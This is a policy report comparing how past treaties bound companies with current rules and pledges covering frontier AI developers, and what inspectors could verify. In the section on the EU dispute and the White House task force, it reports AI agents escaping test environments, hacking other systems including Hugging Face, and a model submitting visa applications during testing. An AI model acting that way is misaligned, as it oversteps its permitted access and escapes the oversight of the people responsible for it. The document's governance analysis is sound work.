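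Governments left the working rules for the WHO Pandemic Agreement's system of pathogen access and benefit-sharing to an annex, and asked negotiators to bring a text to the World Health Assembly in May 2026. The agreement cannot open for signature until the Assembly adopts the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. Adopting the main text in 2025 therefore did not put any duty on companies.

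The hard questions in the negotiations have been about control over companies. Many developing countries wanted standard contracts written into the annex and a requirement that users of sequence data identify themselves. Several countries with large drug industries wanted more room to negotiate and open access to the data. If anyone can download a sequence anonymously, WHO has little to offer a manufacturer in exchange for vaccines. Requiring users to register would strengthen WHO's bargaining position but could slow research in an outbreak. The United States, home to several of the largest manufacturers, left WHO in January 2026 and took no part in the later talks.

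### When telecom companies signed beside states

INTELSAT involved companies more deeply, because they helped to own and run it. States set it up in 1964 to provide satellite links between countries, and its permanent form dates from 1973. Governments signed the main agreement. Each then either signed a linked operating agreement itself or named a telecom body to sign it, which could be a state post office or a private company. The American signatory was Comsat, a private corporation that Congress had created in 1962 and whose shares the public could buy.

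The signatories contributed the capital, roughly in proportion to how much they used the satellites, and earned a return on it. Their votes on the board depended on their investment and were capped at 40% each. Comsat's share was 61% in 1964 and fell to about a fifth by the late 1990s. Comsat, a private company, therefore had international rights and debts of its own, though the American government still instructed it on policy.

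A telecom company had good reason to keep to these terms, because for years it had no comparable way to carry calls and television to so many countries. Member states also had to consult INTELSAT before using rival international satellites, to avoid causing it serious economic harm. Private satellites and undersea fibre-optic cables came to compete with it anyway. In 2001 the members turned the business into a private company and kept a small intergovernmental body to oversee its public service commitments.

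INTELSAT is a good precedent for giving companies a formal place in an international body. But it offers little guidance on how to inspect or punish them, because it was a supplier owned by its customers and never had to police their behaviour.

### Making the operator pay for accidents

Several conventions leave the regulation of a company's operations to national regulators and specify in advance who pays for an accident. The tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall in 1967 and spilled most of its crude oil. Two years later, states agreed on a liability convention for oil spills, which they replaced with a stronger version in 1992.

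The tanker's owner is strictly liable, so victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless. The owner avoids liability only in a few cases, such as an act of war. In exchange, the owner's liability has a cap based on the ship's size. The cap is set in special drawing rights (SDRs), a unit of account based on several major currencies. It is 4.51 million SDRs for the first 5,000 gross tons plus 631 for each additional ton, or about 64 million for a ship of 100,000 gross tons. The cap does not apply if the owner caused the damage on purpose, or recklessly and knowing that it would probably result.

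A tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil as cargo must have insurance up to its liability cap, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. Parties to the treaty must keep uninsured tankers out of their ports, including tankers registered in states that have not joined. An owner therefore can't avoid the rule by registering a ship in one of those states without giving up many of its customers.

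When the shipowner's money runs out, an international fund adds more, up to a total of 203 million SDRs for one spill. Oil companies pay for this directly. The fund bills any company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a member state in a year, and it can sue if the company does not pay. But the fund has the same weakness as the OPCW. It relies on governments to report how much oil each company received, so it cannot bill a company that a government leaves out.

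Nuclear liability conventions from the 1960s work in a similar way. The operator of a plant is strictly liable and must have insurance or other financial cover, and victims cannot sue the firms that supplied the plant. Under the version of the Paris Convention in force since 2022, states in most cases cannot cap an operator's liability below €700 million. The Soviet Union had joined none of these conventions when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, so farmers in other countries could not use them to claim for contaminated crops.

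Except for the oil fund's bills, these duties apply to companies through national law and national courts, much as an airline's liability does under the Warsaw Convention. They still change what companies do every day, because an insurer that may have to pay has a reason to inspect the ship or plant first. They work less well for harms that are hard to trace to one operator or too large for any insurer to cover.

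### What held each company in place

| Company | What binds it | What it can lose | How it might get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear operator in the EU | Treaty law and Commission decisions | Control over its safeguards, or its uranium | Its state leaves Euratom |
| Deep-sea miner | A contract, and its sponsor's law | The sole right to explore a site | A licence from a state outside the Convention |
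| Flu vaccine maker | A contract with WHO | Access to virus samples | Working from a published genetic sequence |
| INTELSAT signatory | The operating agreement | Its investment and its satellite links | Rival satellites and cables |
| Tanker owner | National law under a convention | Entry to ports | Trading only with states outside the convention |

Only Euratom could have made a company comply if the company needed nothing from it, because national authorities must enforce its decisions. States gave the Commission that power while the nuclear industry was still small, and they have rarely agreed to anything like it since.

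The other bodies had influence over companies because they controlled something the companies wanted, and that influence weakened once companies could get it elsewhere. This took decades at INTELSAT. The same happened to the Seabed Authority before anyone had mined commercially under its rules, because one powerful state was willing to issue its own licences. The tanker rules have lasted better because a tanker owner avoiding them would need to find other ports for its oil, and most large oil importers apply these rules or, like the United States, have strict ones of their own.

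## The rules and pledges that cover frontier AI developers now

The European Commission, which can also put a nuclear operator under outside administration, has had direct powers over frontier AI developers since 2 August 2026. No AI treaty goes as far. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights lets each state party choose whether to apply its principles to private companies or deal with them in some other way. Beyond EU and national law, developers have signed voluntary pledges, and some governments have proposed an international institution that does not exist yet.

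### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Each company must publish a summary of the content it used to train the model, and most must also keep technical documentation.

The EU AI Act sets stricter duties for companies whose models pose "systemic risk", which it presumes when a model's training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. About 3,250 of Nvidia's H200 chips could do that much computing in 90 days at 40% of their maximum speed, and Meta used nearly four times that much to train Llama 3.1 405B. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The company can argue that its model does not belong in this class, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold if it has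 similar capabilities. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

A company with a systemic-risk model must test it, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice adds detail, such as a five-day deadline for the first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, but it must still comply with the Act.

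The Commission has four main powers:

1. It can ask for documents and information.
2. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. The company must give them access, which can include the source code.
3. It can require the company to correct a breach, reduce a serious risk, or restrict or withdraw the model.
4. It can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

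A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum is €15 million, or 15% of turnover. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing to give it access to a model.

EU evaluators can test a model in an American data centre over the internet, whereas American export officers need China's consent to visit a buyer in China. The developer has to cooperate if it wants to sell in the EU, but it can avoid the Act by keeping its models out of the EU, which limits the Commission's power. The Act's rules on models also give evaluators no right to enter a company's premises, a right that Euratom's inspectors have.

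### The dispute over unreleased models

On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The companies may have a defence, because Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption covers the tests in question. If they are right, a developer could use its most capable model internally for months before the Commission had any power over it.

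The Commission has two possible replies. The first is that the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent that reaches another company's servers is clearly operating outside the laboratory. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape does not fit that definition well. The second reply is stronger. It rests on Article 55, which requires developers to assess risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. That wording makes little sense if the duty begins only at release. A company could answer that Article 55 applies only once a model is on the market, and the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide. Drafters of an AI treaty could avoid this dispute by stating whether its duties begin with training or with release.

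### What California makes developers publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Llama 3.1 405B would fall below it. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must:

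- publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, secure their models and use outside evaluators, and review it every year
- publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of their risk assessments
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

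The law defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It also protects employees who report such dangers. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including when a large developer fails to follow its own published framework. The EU's maximum fine for a big company is far higher.

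*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safeguards while giving government the means to check their claims. So far those means are limited, because officials receive reports but SB 53 gives them no right to test a model themselves. Singer and colleagues recommend that California strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that it learns enough about serious incidents. It may not learn enough now, partly because most categories in the law's definition of a critical safety incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, so a developer might not have to report a break-in that hurt nobody.

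SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's takes effect in 2027.

### What developers and states promised in Paris

The Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026 puts companies and governments under the same text. In the version on Government.nl, developers of frontier models commit to:

- disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks
- support testing by qualified independent evaluators, where this is appropriate, proportionate to the risk and consistent with existing practice
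- build in ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use
- work on a clear governance structure with independent oversight.

They use weaker verbs on other matters. They "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove the safeguards from models with downloadable weights, and "recognize" the importance of internal testing and of protecting their own researchers.

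The shutdown promise is the firmest of these. It is not qualified by "where appropriate", and it covers training and internal use, where the EU Act's reach is disputed. The promise on independent testing is much looser, because a company could say that its existing arrangements satisfy it.

Governments promise less on their own. They commit to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers, and they recognise a need for clear rules on who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage. Together with the developers and researchers, they promise a common framework for evaluating models, publication of non-sensitive results in a standard format, and faster sharing of information about serious incidents.

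In the strictest-sounding joint promise, all signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. In the EU, the promise mostly repeats what the law already requires. In the United States, where Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, a developer has few official standards to comply with beyond those of states such as California.

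The text and list of signatories changed soon after publication. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states and ten companies. The Dutch government's list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but leaves out Sakana AI, a Japanese developer. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text include "verification", a word missing from the Canadian version, among the urgent priorities, but neither makes anyone responsible for it.

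The United States and China did not sign, though the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions. Stanciuc reported that Google and Meta did not sign either. Nor did SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, or any Chinese developer. The signatories set no common limits on risk. They created no inspectorate, penalties or secretariat, and agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

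### The White House accord

Six companies signed an American pledge: Google, Meta, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia. President Trump published it on 29 September 2026 as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using his preferred name for AI, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess those controls, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The controls are meant to monitor what models can do and stop them from hacking other systems. Some companies were already taking some of these steps.

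The pledge had no deadlines until early December, when the companies agreed them with a White House task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

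These steps are more precise than anything in the Paris Declaration. An outsider can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor, but learning what the auditor found may be much harder. The company chooses and pays the auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's board. A chemical firm, by contrast, cannot choose its OPCW inspectors, and their findings go to its government and the OPCW.

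Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Critics thought this left too much to the companies. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was more favorable. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* calls the plan in many ways a positive step that leaves questions open.

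The accord might still have legal effects. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a false public statement about safety audits could count as deception. The FTC's chairman also helps to lead the task force, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The signatories accepted in the accord's text that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

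The task force has already gone slightly beyond the accord. Its first action came after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

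Under an earlier American scheme, created by an order from June 2026, developers can give national security agencies early access to the models that are most capable of cyberattacks. Companies may decline, and the government gains no power to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

A company can also withdraw a promise it made by itself. Anthropic's safety policy used to commit the company to pause development if it could not show adequate safeguards before a model crossed a capability threshold. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) recounts that Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". That is a good argument for common rules, and a reason to doubt that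 any pledge that puts a company at a disadvantage will last while its rivals are not bound by it.

### The call for an international institution

Seven weeks before the Paris meeting, a group of governments asked for more in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to have safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

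On 21 September 2026 the signatories of the Call were leaders or ministers of 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, plus the president of the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. The British, French and Japanese leaders later signed the Paris Declaration, which mentions a new institution only through its reference to the Call.

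The proposal is at a very early stage. Its supporters have asked other states to explore an institution, but have not said whether it would have inspectors, who would pay for it or what would happen to a company that refused to cooperate. The two governments that could bring in most frontier developers through their own laws have not joined them.

The UN Security Council met to discuss AI on 23 September. The Paris signatories cite that meeting as groundwork for cooperation but mention no decision from it. The Council can require every UN member to regulate its companies, as it did for weapons-related exports in Resolution 1540. But the United States and China can each veto a resolution, so this route depends on both governments, as a treaty does.

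The United States and China have agreed on one small step, a channel for handling AI incidents, which they decided to set up during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. A few days later, Trump made clear that he did not want to go much further. "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading," he told reporters, according to Rugaber and colleagues.

The next attempt may come through the G20, the group of large economies, which the United Kingdom will chair in 2027. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during that presidency. After the Paris meeting, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported that the British government wanted to bring international AI standards to the G20. The group's main advantage over the Paris signatories is that it includes both the United States and China.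 But its communiqués are political commitments, so any legal duty on developers would still need a treaty or national laws.

### The OPCW's approach to AI companies

The OPCW, which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, already has a reason to deal with AI developers. AI tools can help chemists find new ways to make a molecule and predict how toxic it will be, which could also make it easier to design a chemical weapon. The OPCW published a report on AI and the Convention in March 2026. It is consulting industry and academics, and Sofi reports that it wants AI companies to engage with it.

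The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to outlaw helping anyone to make chemical weapons, so a developer that knowingly gave such help would already be breaking national law in most countries. But the declarations companies make under the Convention cover chemicals and plants, not AI models. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has no right to see a developer's tests of whether its model can help someone make sarin, or to ask for such tests before a release.

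Anthropic and OpenAI have been hiring chemical weapons specialists. Sofi points out that their work resembles that of treaty inspectors, but they answer to company managers and have no duty to report their findings to the OPCW. Sofi proposes requiring companies to disclose such evaluations to an outside expert body. A government could require this of its own developers without amending the Convention, and could then choose to share the results with the OPCW. The results would need strong protection, since a detailed account of how a model helps with a nerve agent could be dangerous.

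### Duty, access and penalty compared

| Instrument | Legal duty on developers | Outside access to models | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents | The Commission or its experts can evaluate them | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal from the EU market |
| SB 53 | Publish a framework and reports, report incidents | None, though the state receives reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
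| June 2026 US order | None | US agencies, if the company agrees | None |
| White House accord | None | An auditor that the company hires | None |
| Paris Declaration | None | Independent evaluators, "where appropriate" | None |
| Call for Control | None; asks for mandatory testing | Asks for "sufficient access" for evaluators | None proposed |

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that signed both the Paris Declaration and the White House accord. They are also subject to an EU law and a California law because they sell in the EU and do business in California, so they have more commitments than any other developer. Google and Meta are subject to the same two laws but signed only the White House accord.

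A Chinese developer that stays out of the EU and California has no commitments under any of these instruments, but it answers to Chinese regulators. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the public generative AI services that could influence opinion. Those rules don't cover models that a company is still developing and has not offered to the public. Under the disputed reading of the EU Act, it would not cover them either.

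## Why some industries accepted oversight and others blocked it

Some of the companies that signed the American and Paris pledges are also asking for binding rules. Industries reacted differently to earlier treaties. American chemical makers helped write the Chemical Weapons Convention and then lobbied for it. American drug makers opposed routine inspections under a similar plan for biological weapons. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, went from resisting limits to giving up the product between 1986 and 1988.

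### Chemical makers and the weapons ban

American chemical companies, some of which had made poison gas in the First World War, successfully lobbied against Senate ratification of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned its use. The Office of Technology Assessment traces the industry's later change of position on such treaties to the Vietnam War, when public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced companies that military work could badly damage their image.

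In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), whose members owned more than 90% of American production capacity, began to support a global ban on chemical weapons. Its members no longer made these weapons, so a ban would cost them no sales. They also wanted to help write the treaty rather than accept one written by others, and they knew that opposing a ban on poison gas would look bad.

Senior executives from ten companies met American officials regularly. After a conference in Canberra in 1989, an international industry group also met the negotiators in Geneva and helped shape the inspection procedures. Companies opened working plants for trial inspections, which let both sides learn what inspectors needed to see.

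In June 1991 the CMA and its foreign counterparts asked for wider inspections than governments had planned. The draft treaty focused on plants making dual-use chemicals, which were mostly in Western countries. The associations proposed random inspections of every plant that could make a warfare agent or its precursors, so that companies elsewhere would share the burden. Governments accepted only part of this. The United States liked the idea at first, then worried about military sites that held the same chemicals, and some developing countries wanted to protect their young chemical industries.

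The Convention also hurt exporters whose governments stayed out, because from April 2000 its parties could no longer trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-parties. The CMA estimated that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year, roughly 1% of the industry's exports, and made this argument to senators in early 1997. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, led the opposition. On 24 April, five days before the treaty took effect, the Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26 and attached 28 conditions, including the ban on sending samples abroad.

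The industry's lobbying for the treaty helped because opponents said they were protecting American business. But the industry would probably not have won on its own. President Clinton and former President Bush, whose administration had signed the treaty, also backed it.

### Drug makers and the biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned germ weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol, or additional treaty, that would have required declarations from laboratories and factories and allowed visits to them. The main American drug industry group, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), opposed routine visits and wanted investigations only where there was specific evidence of a breach.

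Drug makers had secrets that were harder to protect. A company's most valuable asset may be a strain of microbe, and anyone who took a few cells could grow more. Drug makers' equipment also has both peaceful and military uses. A fermenter, for example, can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). An innocent company might therefore struggle to clear its name after a visit that raised suspicion. They also had no obvious export sales to lose if the protocol failed.

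These objections had some effect. By the spring of 2001 the chairman's draft allowed only a limited number of random visits and let the host government decide how much the visitors saw. The United States rejected it anyway on 25 July 2001, saying that further changes could not fix it. In December it tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the group never met again.

American officials said they opposed the visits partly because of the risk to company secrets. They also argued that the visits would not catch cheats, would expose American work on defences against germ weapons, and would weaken export controls. The worry about defence work had a basis, since press reports in September 2001 revealed secret American projects, including one to build a small germ plant from commercially available parts.

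The government's own objections probably mattered more than the industry's. European governments, several of them with large drug companies, were ready to accept the draft, so concern about commercial secrets alone did not make it unacceptable. PhRMA helped weaken the text, though, which made it easier to argue that the visits would catch nobody. The protocol also lacked business supporters in Washington like those who had helped the chemical treaty through the Senate.

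### DuPont changes sides

DuPont made about half of America's CFCs and a quarter of the world's. After two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, the company publicly promised to stop making them if credible evidence showed a danger to health. It then spent a decade arguing that the evidence was too weak, and in 1980 it helped to found an industry alliance against further American rules. Its position changed in two steps:

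- **September 1986:** the alliance, followed by DuPont, supports an international limit on CFCs.
- **September 1987:** governments agree on the Montreal Protocol, whose first limits stop short of a phase-out.
- **4 March 1988:** DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, refuses a request from three senators to stop production, saying the evidence does not justify dramatic cuts.
- **15 March 1988:** a scientific panel organised by NASA reports that ozone has already thinned over the northern hemisphere.
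- **24 March 1988:** DuPont announces that it will phase out CFCs.

Scientific evidence explains the second step well, since DuPont reversed itself nine days after the panel reported. It explains the first step less well, because in 1986 scientists still disagreed about what caused the Antarctic ozone hole.

Another explanation is that DuPont expected to profit from substitutes. It had a strong research department and told regulators it could sell alternatives within about five years if rules created a market for them. The alternatives would cost several times as much as CFCs, so few customers would buy them unless CFCs were limited. But if profit from substitutes had been the main motive, DuPont would have had little reason to refuse the senators in early March 1988.

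Fear of uneven national rules best fits DuPont's support for international CFC limits in 1986. The United States had banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, while European companies kept selling theirs. An environmental group's lawsuit had since put the Environmental Protection Agency under a court deadline to decide on further rules. DuPont could expect limits at home whatever it did, and an international agreement would also bind its British and French rivals.

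The most likely explanation combines all three. The threat of American rules made a treaty attractive, the new evidence made a phase-out hard to refuse, and the prospect of substitutes made both affordable. It also helped that CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue.

### Conditions that can be checked

The three industries differed in ways that a negotiator could look for in advance.

| Condition | Chemical makers | American drug makers | DuPont |
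|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation at risk from refusing | High, after Vietnam | Low; a visit seemed the greater risk | High, after its public promise |
| Secrets protected | Yes, by rules that companies helped to write | Not to their satisfaction | Hardly an issue, since no international inspectors came |
| Equal burden on rivals | Random inspections worldwide | Little comfort to firms with the most valuable secrets | Limits on European producers too |
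| Market lost by staying out | Up to $600 million of exports a year | None obvious | Sales to the treaty's parties |
| Share of business affected | Paperwork and visits, but no lost product | The core production process | About 2% of revenue |

Three cases are too few to show which condition matters most, and the conditions will fit these cases because they were drawn from them. Industry consent makes a treaty easier to pass, but the state must still consent, and the failed protocol shows that a government can refuse for reasons of its own.

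### What AI companies asked for in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. Their reason was similar to DuPont's, that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The statement came partly from management. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped to shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

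Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had each published a plan by mid-July. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that all three wanted independent tests before release and a single body to set standards, with the United States in charge. They disagreed about how much power the government should have.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei went further and outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators based inside companies, speed limits on using AI to build better AI, and pacing of the whole frontier. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that under his plan a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases.

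OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day, 30 November. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A treaty would have to settle where the first limit should be, who would check it and what would happen to a company that broke it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not specify any of these.

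Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, but Google's detailed plan for the United States is milder. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares that plan with the published positions of four other developers.

| Company | Who would oversee models | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new federal agency | Yes, for a significant risk of catastrophic harm |
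| OpenAI | An existing federal testing centre, with a larger role | Not addressed |
| Google | A new body that industry funds and government supervises | No general power; developers certify themselves |
| Microsoft (2023 plan) | A new regulator | Yes, through licences |
| Meta | Government, with early access to partly trained models | No; it rejects review before release |

Most of these are plans for American law. Anthropic comes closest to proposing a treaty. It suggests an agreement with China, modelled on SALT, the American-Soviet talks of the 1970s that limited nuclear missiles. The agreement would slow how fast AI improves itself.

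### How well the conditions fit

Reputation already has some influence on AI companies. Amodei writes that when recruits tell rival companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those rivals become much more interested in it. VandeHei and Allen report that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. A company that depends on a few hundred scarce researchers has to take their views seriously.

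On secrecy, AI developers look more like drug makers than chemical makers. Daley points out that records of how a company uses its chips could reveal how it organises its most valuable process. Anthropic has begun to work with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, so at least one developer thinks it can manage the risk. But it agreed to this voluntarily, and the risk would be much harder to manage with inspectors from China.

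The companies most often ask for rules that burden them all equally, because slowing down alone puts a company at a disadvantage, but they have no obvious way to get such rules. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks. American law could put the same duty on every American developer, but it could not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls on chips, which Beijing may not see as an equal burden.

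For AI, the threat of losing a market is the weakest of these conditions. An American developer would not lose access to any market today if the United States stayed out of an AI treaty, because no group of states has agreed to exclude companies from non-member states. The EU can keep a model off its market, but its law applies to American companies whether or not the United States joins a treaty. A treaty that limited access to chips, cloud computing or customers to companies from member states would give developers a reason to support joining, like the one the CMA presented to the Senate in 1997.

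AI rules would also affect far more of the business. Chemical companies accepted a ban on weapons they no longer made, and DuPont gave up a small product line. Anthropic and OpenAI's main business is training better models, so their support in principle may weaken once a regulator proposes to delay a particular model.

AI companies are also more willing to accept oversight than their government is, as chemical makers were in June 1991. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, said in September that fears about AI were becoming "a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

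### The regulatory capture dispute

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies have bent regulation to serve themselves, often by keeping competitors out. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that audits and risk assessments are fixed costs, which a large developer can spread over one family of models. A small company that makes many custom models for businesses, he argues, would have to pay them repeatedly.

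A law could meet much of this objection by exempting small developers, as California does from its heaviest duties. The chemical treaty's thresholds have a similar effect, though the Office of Technology Assessment still expected the treaty's paperwork to burden small firms more than large ones. VandeHei and Allen reply instead that small models can be dangerous too, especially if users can download them and remove the safeguards. That may be true, but it would justify fewer exemptions, and so more of the costs that Sacks complains about.

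Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a "cartel" of large companies writing them. Exemptions would not address this objection, which he makes in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* He compares the large companies' plans to the American credit rating system. In 1975 the financial regulator approved three rating firms without publishing criteria for others to qualify. The three firms took payment from the companies whose bonds they rated. After 25 years there were still only three approved firms, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis.

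Gomez has an interest too, since his company competes with the ones he criticises. His comparison still shows a weakness in any scheme where developers choose and pay their auditors, as they do under the White House accord. Anthropic's proposal to assign assessors at random would reduce that problem, and published criteria for becoming an assessor would reduce it further.

Others distrust AI companies that call for regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is currently ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Amodei acknowledges in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that calling for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture before.

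The terms of a rule are better evidence of whether it is good than a company's motive for supporting it. DuPont stood to gain from selling substitutes, and the ozone treaty still worked. The wait of 60 to 90 days would fall hardest on the company with the strongest model, so it would be odd for a leader to seek it only to hold back rivals. Costly licences for every developer would be much more suspicious. Amodei's plan combines a waiting period, which would delay the leader, with audits, which would cost every developer money. How the burden was divided would depend on which developers the law exempted.

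## What inspectors could check at an AI developer

Inspectors would need something definite to check in the audits that AI companies have proposed. Chemical inspectors compare the declared quantity of a listed chemical with tanks, logs and invoices. AI developers have no exact equivalent of that quantity, but a treaty could require them to declare any of six things.

| Object | What the developer declares | Evidence for it | What stays unseen |
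|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Number, type and location | Sales records, a count on site, location signals | Undeclared chips; what the chips compute |
| Data centres | Site, owner and capacity | Satellite images, electricity records, a visit | Small sites; which customer uses which chips |
| Training runs | Dates, total operations, purpose | Chip logs, power readings, a rerun of part of the work | Runs on undeclared chips; later improvements to the model |
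| Model evaluations | Tests, results, version tested | A repeat of the tests on the same model | Abilities that the tests don't bring out |
| Safety procedures | Written rules and who can stop a release | Documents, interviews, access logs | Whether staff follow the rules between visits |
| Incident reports | What happened and the response | System logs, staff accounts, victims' records | Incidents that nobody noticed or reported |

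Chips are the closest equivalent to the declared chemical, because an inspector can count them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, so inspectors could check buyers' declarations against its production records. But counting chips doesn't show whether a model is dangerous. Inspectors can learn more about that from test results and safety procedures, which are much harder to measure.

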